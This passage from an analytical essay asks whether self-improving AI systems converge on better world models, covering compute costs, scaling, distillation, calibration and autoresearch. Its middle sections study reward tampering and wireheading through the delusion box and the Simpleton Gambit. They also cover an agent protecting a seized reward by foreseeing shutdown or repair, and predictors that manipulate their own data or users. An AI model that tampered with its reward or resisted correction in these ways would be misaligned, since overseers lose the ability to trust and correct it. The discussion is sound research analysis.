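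Such an observer gains nothing by pursuing better prediction, because no amount of computation available to it would improve its forecasts. Most data lie between this case and a simple pattern. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes according to a few short rules. An observer with enough computing power can simulate the grid exactly from the rules alone. An observer with less power does better to learn the shapes that emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they interact.

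Finzi and colleagues' definitions support the weak convergence claim in one respect. A longer time limit can never lengthen the best total code, because every model that met the old limit also meets the new one. A system that gains computing power therefore has a compressor available that is at least as good as before, though it may be a different kind. With a larger budget, the Game of Life observer could replace a large catalogue of shapes with a few rules. Two systems with the same data but different budgets may therefore have good reason to use very different models, which counts against the strong claim.

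A related measure, predictive V-information, counts only the information that a given class of models can use. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that under this measure, computation can create information, which ordinary information theory rules out. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for someone who can't break the cipher.

Computing in advance can have the same effect. Sunehag points out that the rules of chess are short but determine the correct result of every endgame. Computing a table of those results takes an enormous amount of work, but looking one up takes very little. He calls what a system can achieve with a given amount of work its "grasp", and calls succeeding through a lot of work "grind". He counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each successor can make comparable further improvements with less work. By this standard,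 a system could improve for many generations by doing the same things with less work, without becoming more accurate.

### The energy cost of useless memory

So far the cost of computing has been a reason to accept worse forecasts. In physics there is a result that points the other way. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, study a small system, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal. Its state carries some information about the signal's current value, $I_{\text{mem}}$. It also carries some information about the next value, $I_{\text{pred}}$. They prove that

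$$\frac{\langle W_{\text{diss}} \rangle}{k_B T} = I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$$

The left side is the average work the system wastes as heat while the signal changes, divided by Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. The right side is the memory that doesn't help predict the next value, measured with natural logarithms.

Suppose a lamp has a 10% chance of switching on or off at each step, and a device's state always matches the lamp's. The device has 1 bit of memory, of which 0.531 bits help predict the lamp's next state. At each step, it wastes the energy equivalent of the other 0.469 bits. This waste would rise to 1 bit if the lamp had a 50% chance of switching, and fall to zero if the lamp never switched.

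The proof assumes that the system stays in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature and starts in equilibrium with them. It also assumes that the system's next state depends only on its present state and the signal, and that the system doesn't affect the signal. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) adds that the derivation assumes the sensor loses free energy as it settles toward equilibrium.

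An agent in the ordinary sense breaks one of these conditions, because its actions change what it will observe. The amounts of energy are also tiny. At room temperature, remembering a useless bit wastes about 0.017 electronvolts, around 3% of the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. That might matter to a molecular motor, but present computers waste far more on every operation for other reasons, so the energy wasted on useless bits adds almost nothing to their electricity use.

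Even for molecules, useless memory accounts for only part of the wasted energy. Summed over many steps, the energy wasted on useless memory sets a lower limit on the total, because the system also wastes energy as it settles after each change. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found in simple models that useless memory accounts for all the waste when the signal changes extremely slowly, but not when it changes faster.

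The most important condition for the convergence claim is that the system has some memory. A stone that stores nothing about the lamp has no useless memory, so it satisfies the equation perfectly. This is why Still and colleagues conclude that a system must predict if it keeps a memory and runs as efficiently as possible. A system can save energy by improving its forecasts, but it can also do so by forgetting, unless its task requires memory.

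### When a wrong forecast wastes work

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) suggests a broader version of this idea for agents that can't stop interacting with their environment. If acting, storing memories and revising a policy all use resources, an agent that predicts well faces fewer surprises and wastes less computation. The need to save resources would then push it toward better forecasts even if nobody rewarded prediction.

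A computer processor often guesses which instruction it will need next and starts work on it early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work. Suppose each wrong guess wastes 20 steps. Raising the share of correct guesses from 90% to 95% then saves an average of one step per guess, so the better predictor saves steps overall only if it adds less than one step per guess.

Csaky offers this as an untested hypothesis in a working draft. He says it would be wrong if tighter limits made agents do less without predicting any better. That outcome seems likely for any agent that loses little by doing nothing.

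In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) treat learning as one of three kinds of saving. A machine has limited energy, time and input, and they call using less of any of these compression. Compressing energy makes a machine efficient, compressing time makes it effective, and compressing input is learning. They argue that the three support each other, because what a machine learns can help it save energy and time, which leaves more of both for learning.

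Steunebrink and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine may have to trade energy against time, and their own example shows that speed can improve without any new knowledge of the world. Someone who has just been taught to tie shoelaces might take ten seconds. With practice, this falls to three, although the person knows no more about knots. The researchers compare this to compiling a program, which makes it run faster without changing what it does. A change like this in a predictor would not affect its log loss, so "compression" in their sense includes much that doesn't improve prediction.

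### Smaller models with longer training

Companies that build language models face the two-predictor choice on a large scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers studied how to get the lowest log loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Their rule of thumb, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

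The rule leaves out the computation used after training, when every token a model reads or writes for a customer takes computation in proportion to the model's size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included this computation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated the gains from such long training.

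Most developers now go far past the rule. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the figures for 257 models.

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture of experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can appear to follow the rule when all of them are counted. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters. But only 37 billion are active at a time, so it trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter.

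The loss of accuracy is clearest for a single model. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B took about $7.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, more than Chinchilla. Under the 20-token rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 78 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. If the rule is right, that model would have predicted text better.

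The 78-billion-parameter model would also have needed nearly ten times as much computation to run as the smaller one. Training the larger model and running it on ten trillion tokens would take about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, compared with $0.9 \times 10^{24}$ for the smaller one. The developers gave up accuracy to save computation. They also made the smaller model more accurate than it would otherwise be by training it on about 95 times as many tokens as the rule recommends for its size.

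Using a model that takes less compute to run can also improve the final answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that training a small model for a long time is worthwhile when a developer plans to generate many answers to each question, because the small model can make more attempts with the same compute. The extra attempts can raise the share of problems solved without improving any single prediction.

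Longer training also requires more data. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the recommended amount. Developers can't keep increasing that amount for long without running out of useful text.

### Distillation and cheaper models

Developers can also make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. In the usual form, the small "student" learns from the probabilities that the large "teacher" gives to every possible next token. The training lowers

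$$\sum_i P_{\text{teacher}}(i)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{student}}(i)}$$

averaged over many texts. This is the student's expected log loss if the teacher's probabilities were the true ones. If the teacher gives "rain" 70%, "snow" 20% and "sleet" 10%, the student learns from all three numbers, whereas the original text would show it only the one word that came next.

In distillation, a student model is still trained to predict, but it predicts a teacher model's probabilities instead of the world's. A perfect student would therefore copy the teacher's mistakes. The student can have far fewer layers than the teacher, or a different architecture.

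Companies commonly sell such smaller models alongside their largest, and in 2026 they often market a cheaper model as nearly as good. The cheaper model can get nearly the same test scores and still make worse forecasts. On a question with two possible answers, a test that counts only correct answers gives the same score to a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 60% and one that assigns it 90%. A customer has reason to pay for the difference only if they need to know how far to trust the answer.

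OpenAI moved resources away from general prediction when it developed GPT-5. Each of its earlier models had used more training compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had very likely broken this pattern, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and usually rewards it for good answers or completed tasks.

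Disappointing results from the larger model may have contributed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, extra compute was more useful in post-training than in lowering the log loss on text, at least for a while. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat the exception. Once post-training has grown large enough, extra compute may again be more useful for training a bigger model.

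### When savings pay for more accuracy

In the two-predictor calculation, if the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, the predictor that uses more computing becomes worth running once a saved bit is worth 45 units of computing at the old price, instead of 450. Changes that only save computing, such as the faster training code that some AI systems now write, can therefore lead to better forecasts later.

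*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes test environments so complex that an agent can always predict better with more capacity, meaning the information it can retain about its past. In one such environment, the best possible error for an agent with capacity $c$ is proportional to $1/c$, where error is the average gap between the agent's log loss and that of the true probabilities.

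If an agent loses $A/c$ to bad forecasts and pays a price $p$ for each unit of capacity, its total cost is

$$\frac{A}{c} + pc$$

which is lowest when $c = \sqrt{A/p}$. If the price falls to a hundredth, the best capacity rises tenfold and the error falls to a tenth. If the price stays the same and bad forecasts become four times as harmful, the capacity doubles and the error halves. In an environment like this, a system that keeps making its own computing cheaper would keep improving its forecasts, as the weak convergence claim predicts. But Kumar and colleagues chose this relationship as a requirement for simulations, and it may not hold for a particular system's tasks. An agent whose tasks require only a few simple forecasts would soon have nothing worth buying, and could spend its savings on something else.

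It also matters whether greater accuracy takes extra computation once or for every forecast. All copies of a system can share the result of a single training run, so the training computation per forecast falls as use grows. A larger model needs more computation for every forecast. A self-improving system that ran in millions of copies would therefore have a strong reason to train its predictor for longer and an equally strong reason to keep it small.

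## When reward can be had without accuracy

Even if computing takes few resources, a system has reason to improve its forecasts only if it can't get the same reward more easily another way. Premise 5 assumes that no easier way exists. But a system's reward is a measurement, which can rise without the result it was meant to track. A heating system that earns a reward when its thermometer reads 20°C could learn to forecast the weather and run the boiler accordingly, or it could warm the thermometer directly. Reward tampering means changing the measurement or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to track.

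### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study reward tampering with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and can alter anything the agent is about to observe. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. If the world sends $o^e_t$ and the agent's program is $d_t$, the agent observes

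$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program leaves everything unchanged. The box represents any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward. Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without the box, it will start using the box once it thinks the probability that one exists is above $1/(2-\bar{r})$, if not sooner. This threshold is 67% for an agent that expects 0.5 per step and 91% for one that expects 0.9.

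The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal once, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. The goal is defined by what the agent observes, so the agent can have the box show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the real task takes ten steps and the fake success takes three, the box is worth trying even if there is only a 1% chance that it exists.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show it something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. It will usually discover how to do this before it understands the rest of its world, because such a predictor makes more mistakes when learning more complex facts. If the worlds that contain a box have a combined prior weight of $2^{-50}$ and the true world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes roughly 50 mistakes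 learning that there is a box and roughly 1,000 learning everything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It already knows what it has programmed the box to show it, so those observations don't help it rule out any. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent is the only one of the four that won't use the box constantly.

The prediction-seeking agent is a serious problem for the idea that systems converge on better prediction. Its final goal is accuracy, and it ends up predicting its own observations perfectly, but it learns nothing more about the world. The reward-seeking agent keeps a better view of its surroundings because it only has to alter the reward and can leave its other observations alone.

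A knowledge-seeking agent could also keep watching tosses of a fair coin forever without getting better at predicting them. In Ring and Orseau's framework the world is a deterministic program, so each toss rewards the agent by ruling out about half of the remaining possibilities by weight. Schmidhuber's proposal to reward progress in compression, instead of compression itself, is one attempt to make both the row of zeros and the coin tosses unrewarding.

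Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems. They also assume that using the box takes no effort and that the agent has explored enough to suspect it exists. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) nevertheless treats it as a known defect that AIXI would eventually seize control of its reward. Stricter tests for self-modification wouldn't prevent this. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine, which requires proof before it modifies itself, could use the box.

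### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent with a delusion box can still think. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduces the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of reward in exchange for that ability. In the human version, a scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone. In the AI version, an agent can replace its own program with one that always takes the same default action, in return for more reward than it could get in any other way.

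LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility would accept the offer, because accepting gives it the highest possible utility. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it will get very little and be unable to do anything about it. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step, and the gambit would give it 1 per step if the offer is genuine and nothing if it isn't. The agent should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

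This self-modification passes the agent's own acceptance test and leaves its successor with no working world model. Like Bostrom's sea squirt, the agent needs good forecasts only until it has made its choice. The case is very artificial, because something else has to keep supplying the reward to an agent that can no longer earn or protect it.

### Judging a change by present goals

Whether an agent would make a change like this depends on how it evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it gets for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1.

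Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't take into account that modifying itself would affect its later actions. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and also predicts how its modified self would act.

Suppose the agent now wins 60% of its games but would win only 5% after the change, because it would no longer favor any move over another.

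| Type of agent | Value per game if it makes the change | Value per game if it doesn't | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 0.6 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.05 | 0.6 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always 1 is optimal. An ignorant agent may or may not modify itself, so it could damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as ones that save computing time.

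Only the realistic agent has to predict what its changed self would do, so it can protect its goals only if its world model includes itself. This somewhat supports premise 2, because an agent that can modify itself has an extra use for good forecasts.

But the theorem about realistic agents guarantees only that the agent keeps its goal, not that its forecasts are accurate. In the model, an agent can change its policy or its utility function but not its beliefs, and it knows in advance what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Exploring usually lowers the reward an agent expects under its current beliefs, so an agent whose world model is mistaken could remove the behavior that would have corrected it.

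The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess player might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report a win after every game. The player would currently count this as a success because its utility is the reward it receives. The Simpleton Gambit works for the same reason. Orseau and Ring's agents already evaluate changes in the realistic way, and the reward-seeking one finds the offer attractive because it currently values the reward signal itself.

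An agent has a reason to tamper with its inputs unless its goal concerns the world instead of those inputs. In a 2012 paper, Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent use its observations to build a model of the world and then calculate utility from that model. A heating system with this kind of goal would predict that warming the thermometer would leave the room cold, so doing it would not increase the system's utility.

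In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. His world model predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he judges that future to be bad even though his future self might not mind it.

This proposal makes accuracy more valuable, because an agent can pursue a goal about the world only as well as it can model the world. Hibbard accepts that his agents need an accurate model, but thinks that agents without one have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

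Hibbard's 2012 paper gives examples of agents that don't delude themselves, but it doesn't prove that no such agent would. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, he proposes another way to keep an agent from corrupting the source of its reward, which is to have the agent learn a model of how it calculates future values.

Both replies are about what an agent would choose. But an outer process that grades variants and keeps the best doesn't use a model of the world to check how a variant got its score, so it may select variants that tamper even if its designers wanted a goal of Hibbard's kind. How often this happens in practice, for example when coding agents cheat on their tests, is a separate question.

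### Protecting a stolen reward

An agent that has seized control of its reward may still need to understand the world. If somebody could switch it off, repair its sensors or rewrite its program, it has to foresee such interference to keep its reward. Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion when they let the environment read and change the agent's code.

In a simplified case, the agent's program is always either the original or a "simpleton" that does nothing useful. The original program can set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step, while the simpleton gets 0, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is intact. The best possible reward-seeking agent therefore behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

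Such an agent already gets the highest possible reward at each step, so it can gain more only by lasting longer. Good forecasts could help it a great deal with this. If it cares about the next 1,000 steps and has a 1% chance of losing its program at each step, it can expect a total reward of about 99. If it learned enough about the threats to lower the risk to 0.1% per step, it could expect about 632.

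But a model that is good enough for survival may be narrow. It only has to cover possible threats and ways to avoid them, and the agent may not explore further because exploring seems dangerous. Ring and Orseau describe a survival-seeking agent that stops taking an action for good once it thinks the action is likely enough to make the environment delete its program for a step. Like an agent with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

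The reward-seeking agent can use the box to alter its reward and still watch for threats, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see threats while they use it. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box. Even looking for danger makes the prediction-seeking agent do worse, because new information about a complex world leads to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau think this agent may find the box very tempting despite the danger.

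An agent that values only reward can have a better reason to keep an accurate world model than one that values only accurate prediction. The reason depends on the agent being in danger and caring about the future. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent that has changed its own goal might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In that case it would have no use for forecasts.

### Making the world easier to predict

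A predictor that can change the events it predicts can raise its score without a delusion box. An online news service might score its recommender on how well it predicts which article each user will click. The recommender can raise its score by learning more about the users, but also by narrowing their interests or driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study when learning systems do this. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift", and stress that such changes can be good. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own forecasts false. They are concerned with whether a system learns to cause such a change because it improves its score, when its designers didn't intend it to.

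In their simplest test, a program forecasts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best forecast is zero for each. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that forecasts zero for both has an average squared error of 2 per round. A program that always forecasts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has, after the first round, an average error of about 1.25 on the second number and none on the first. Its total error is lower even though its forecast for the second number is worse.

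Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training led to honest forecasts. It adjusts a program to reduce its current error, so a forecast's effect on the next round doesn't influence the adjustment. They then added an outer process called population-based training, which trains many programs at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of programs from the best 20%. It also randomly changes the settings that control how each program learns. With large populations, the programs often learned to give the dishonest forecast, even though success was still measured by the error.

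This result is relevant to self-improvement because population-based training generates variants and keeps those that score well. Krueger and colleagues found that shorter intervals and larger populations made the dishonest behavior more common. Shorter intervals give the outer process more chances to intervene, and a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual program that benefits from changing its data.

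A second test used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 immediately but lowers it by 1 in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the programs to maximise only the immediate reward, which should make them defect every time. Many programs under population-based training cooperated instead, even when the outer process compared them after every round.

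An outer process that compares programs on only one round can still select for long-term benefits. The likely explanation is that a program cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit when programs are compared. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, could develop the same pattern without any outer process. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

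Krueger and colleagues also built a simplified news service. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who see articles they don't like become less likely to return. In 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender's predictions improve faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Population-based training increased these changes only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60% and reduced them below that level, so only the stronger predictors seem to have exploited the opportunity to change their users.

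The simulation always lets recommendations change users, so it can't show how large the effect is in real services. It does show that falling prediction error doesn't prove that a system has a better world model. If a service has four equally common types of user, an ideal predictor needs 2 bits to identify the next visitor's type. If three of the types leave, it needs 0 bits, and so does a predictor that has no information except which type remains. To test the weak convergence claim fairly, researchers would have to score successive versions of a system on data that none of those versions could influence.

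Krueger and colleagues partly remedied this with a method they call context swapping. They moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that when one program made its surroundings easier to predict, another program got the benefit. In most versions of the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of ordinary training, although with small populations and very short intervals it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in the news simulation.

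### Prediction as an end in itself

Given these results, a system whose only final goal was accurate prediction would have reason to prefer a predictable world to an interesting one, and to make its own world more predictable if it could. Making accuracy the final goal therefore may not answer the objection that most agents value prediction only as a means.

An agent that uses forecasts as a means to another goal is less prone to this failure. A ferry captain wouldn't want a false tide table, even one whose perfectly regular tides were easy to predict, because the captain needs to know the real tides to avoid running aground.

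*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding means as if they were ends can go badly wrong. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. From there, it can occasionally reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step but leads to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state.

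Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 20. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose somebody notices that the intermediate state is useful and mistakenly gives it a reward of 1. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal will average about 0.21 per step under the new rewards, but it can get 1 per step by staying in the intermediate state forever. Under the original rewards, staying there gives −1 per step, the worst result possible.

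Marklund and colleagues discuss rewards in general, so the example applies to prediction by analogy. Developers who want a system to find new medicines might also reward it for accurate forecasts, because these help to find medicines. If discoveries are rare and easy forecasts are plentiful, the system may get the most reward by making easy forecasts and never discovering anything. Marklund and colleagues expect this failure when the final goal is hard to reach often and the means is easy to repeat. If making accurate forecasts also leads to discoveries, a small reward for prediction might do no harm.

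### Right answers with the wrong confidence

A system can also be rewarded for good answers without being rewarded for knowing how good they are. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance should be correct. Calibration is necessary for low log loss but doesn't guarantee it, since a forecaster that always predicts the average frequency is also calibrated.

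A language model may face many similar questions with two possible answers, A and B, where A is right 70% of the time. When the model is first trained to predict text, it does best by giving A a probability of 70%, which makes its average log loss 0.88 bits. Developers then give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model still picks A only 70% of the time, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always picks A, it will be right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes its probability for A toward 100%. At 99%, the model gives more right answers than before, but its average log loss has risen to 2.00 bits.

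OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, contains a well-known example of this kind of change. On part of a multiple-choice test, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The model's average score on a collection of multiple-choice exams hardly changed, however, going from 73.7% to 74.0%. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward.

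One remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a probability $q$ that it is right. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second part is the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the model's expected reward is highest when it states $q = p$, and that reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

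Mehul Damani and co-authors tested a reward of this form in 2025 on questions that required combining facts from several documents. With a right-or-wrong reward alone, their model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Adding the Brier score to the reward cut the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 62.1%.

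Log loss would be riskier for the same purpose. The table shows the highest expected reward a model can get from an answer, assuming it states its confidence honestly and log loss is measured in bits.

| Chance that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong reward only | With Brier score subtracted | With log loss subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
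| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

In the last column, a certainly wrong answer scores higher than a probably right one. Unless the model is at least 77% sure of its best answer, it will score higher by giving an answer it knows is false and assigning it a probability of zero. A larger reward for right answers would lower this threshold but never remove it. The model has to predict whether its own answer is right, so giving a false answer would make its world easier to predict, as the news recommender did.

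Developers can also subtract points for wrong answers and let the model decline to answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one gains 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Like the fruit farmer, it faces a single cutoff and has no reason to distinguish 80% from 99%. To reward accurate confidence in general, the developers would have to vary the penalty and tell the model what it was each time.

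Training on right-or-wrong rewards may destroy information in a model, or it may only distort the probabilities the model reports. Suppose a trained model gives 99% to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 99.9% to answers that are right 95% of the time. Its probabilities are wrong, but anyone with a record of how often its past answers were right could get good forecasts by replacing 99% with 70% and 99.9% with 95%. The difference between the two groups would be lost from the model's answers only if it gave both the same probability, and even then the network's internal activity might still contain that information.

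GPT-4's exam scores barely changed after post-training, which suggests that post-training mostly changed the confidence it reports. This evidence is incomplete because exam scores don't measure confidence. Damani and co-authors show that a model can learn to state its confidence accurately while giving about as many right answers. Their result doesn't show that a model trained only on right and wrong answers still has information about how likely its answers are to be right, because the model may have learned this from the new reward.

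On the broad definition of a world model, a system whose reports are overconfident may still contain accurate information about the world. But a self-improvement process that scores answers only as right or wrong could, in a later version, overwrite the part of that information that affects only confidence, without changing the score.

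## What present self-improvement systems are selected for

Training that rewards only right answers can make a model's stated confidence less accurate, so the convergence claim depends partly on which tests developers use to decide whether to accept a change. Some recent systems select for lower log loss, while others select for faster computation or more tasks solved.

### Selecting for log loss

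The clearest case of a system selected for prediction is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In it, a coding agent, such as Claude or Codex, edits the program that trains a small language model. The agent may change the model's architecture, its size or its optimizer, which is the method that adjusts the weights. After each edit, the program trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the score beats the best so far and discards it otherwise. One graphics processor can run about a hundred of these experiments overnight.

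The score is the log loss in bits per byte of text. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses the same test, adds up the log loss over all the tokens and divides by the length of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B \ln 2}\sum_i \ln\frac{1}{q_i}$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes and $q_i$ is again the model's probability for the $i$-th token. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. If one model codes a 1,000-byte text as 250 tokens at 4 bits each and another codes it as 200 tokens at 5 bits each, both score 1 bit per byte.

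In one overnight run, Karpathy's agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The improved model could compress a gigabyte of similar text to about 121 megabytes instead of 125, not counting the size of the model.

In a longer run of two days, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the agent found these changes on a 12-layer model, and that they also worked when combined on a 24-layer model. They cut the larger model's training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

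That training time comes from the leaderboard of *nanochat*, Karpathy's larger project for training small language models. The leaderboard records how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of tasks called CORE, so it measures how quickly a model succeeds at tasks rather than how well it predicts. Selecting for lower log loss therefore led to faster success on tasks, which supports premise 2, that better forecasts help with most goals. The weak convergence claim needs evidence of the reverse, that selecting for success on tasks leads to better forecasts.

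With 700 attempts, some edits will appear to help by luck. If no edit had a real effect and the score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best one would appear to lower the score by about 0.003. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the changes also helped a larger model on a different test.

Even this test doesn't select purely for prediction. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports seven improvements that a team of agents found on the same task. Some gave the model more parameters per token and some made each training step more useful, but others only made the program faster, so it could fit more training steps into the five minutes. The test therefore measures accuracy for a given amount of computing, much as Russell and Subramanian judge a program by how well it does on a particular machine.

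Karpathy points out that the loop finds the best model for the user's hardware, so people with different computers can't compare their results. For smaller computers, he recommends fewer layers and a simpler version of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens. Two people could run the same loop with the same goal and end up with different designs because they use different computers.

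OpenAI's contest to build the best small language model limited the size of the model as well as its training time. Entrants to the main track had ten minutes of training and 16 megabytes for the code and model together. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that the vast majority of them mentioned using coding agents. OpenAI's simple baseline model scored 1.22 bits per byte. At that rate, a gigabyte of text takes about 153 megabytes, or 169 with the model included. When Delétang and colleagues counted the size of Llama 2, the total was larger than the original text. A contest that limits model size selects for something closer to compression in the full sense, where the model counts toward the total.

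Autoresearch is only partly self-improvement. As Kahn notes, the agent tunes a different and much less capable model, so the agent's own forecasts don't change. Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to have agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones, possibly including the agents' successors.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies have long used to search for good model designs. According to Kahn, those methods tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what will work. Better prediction should help the agent too, because it would need fewer experiments if it could predict which edits will help.

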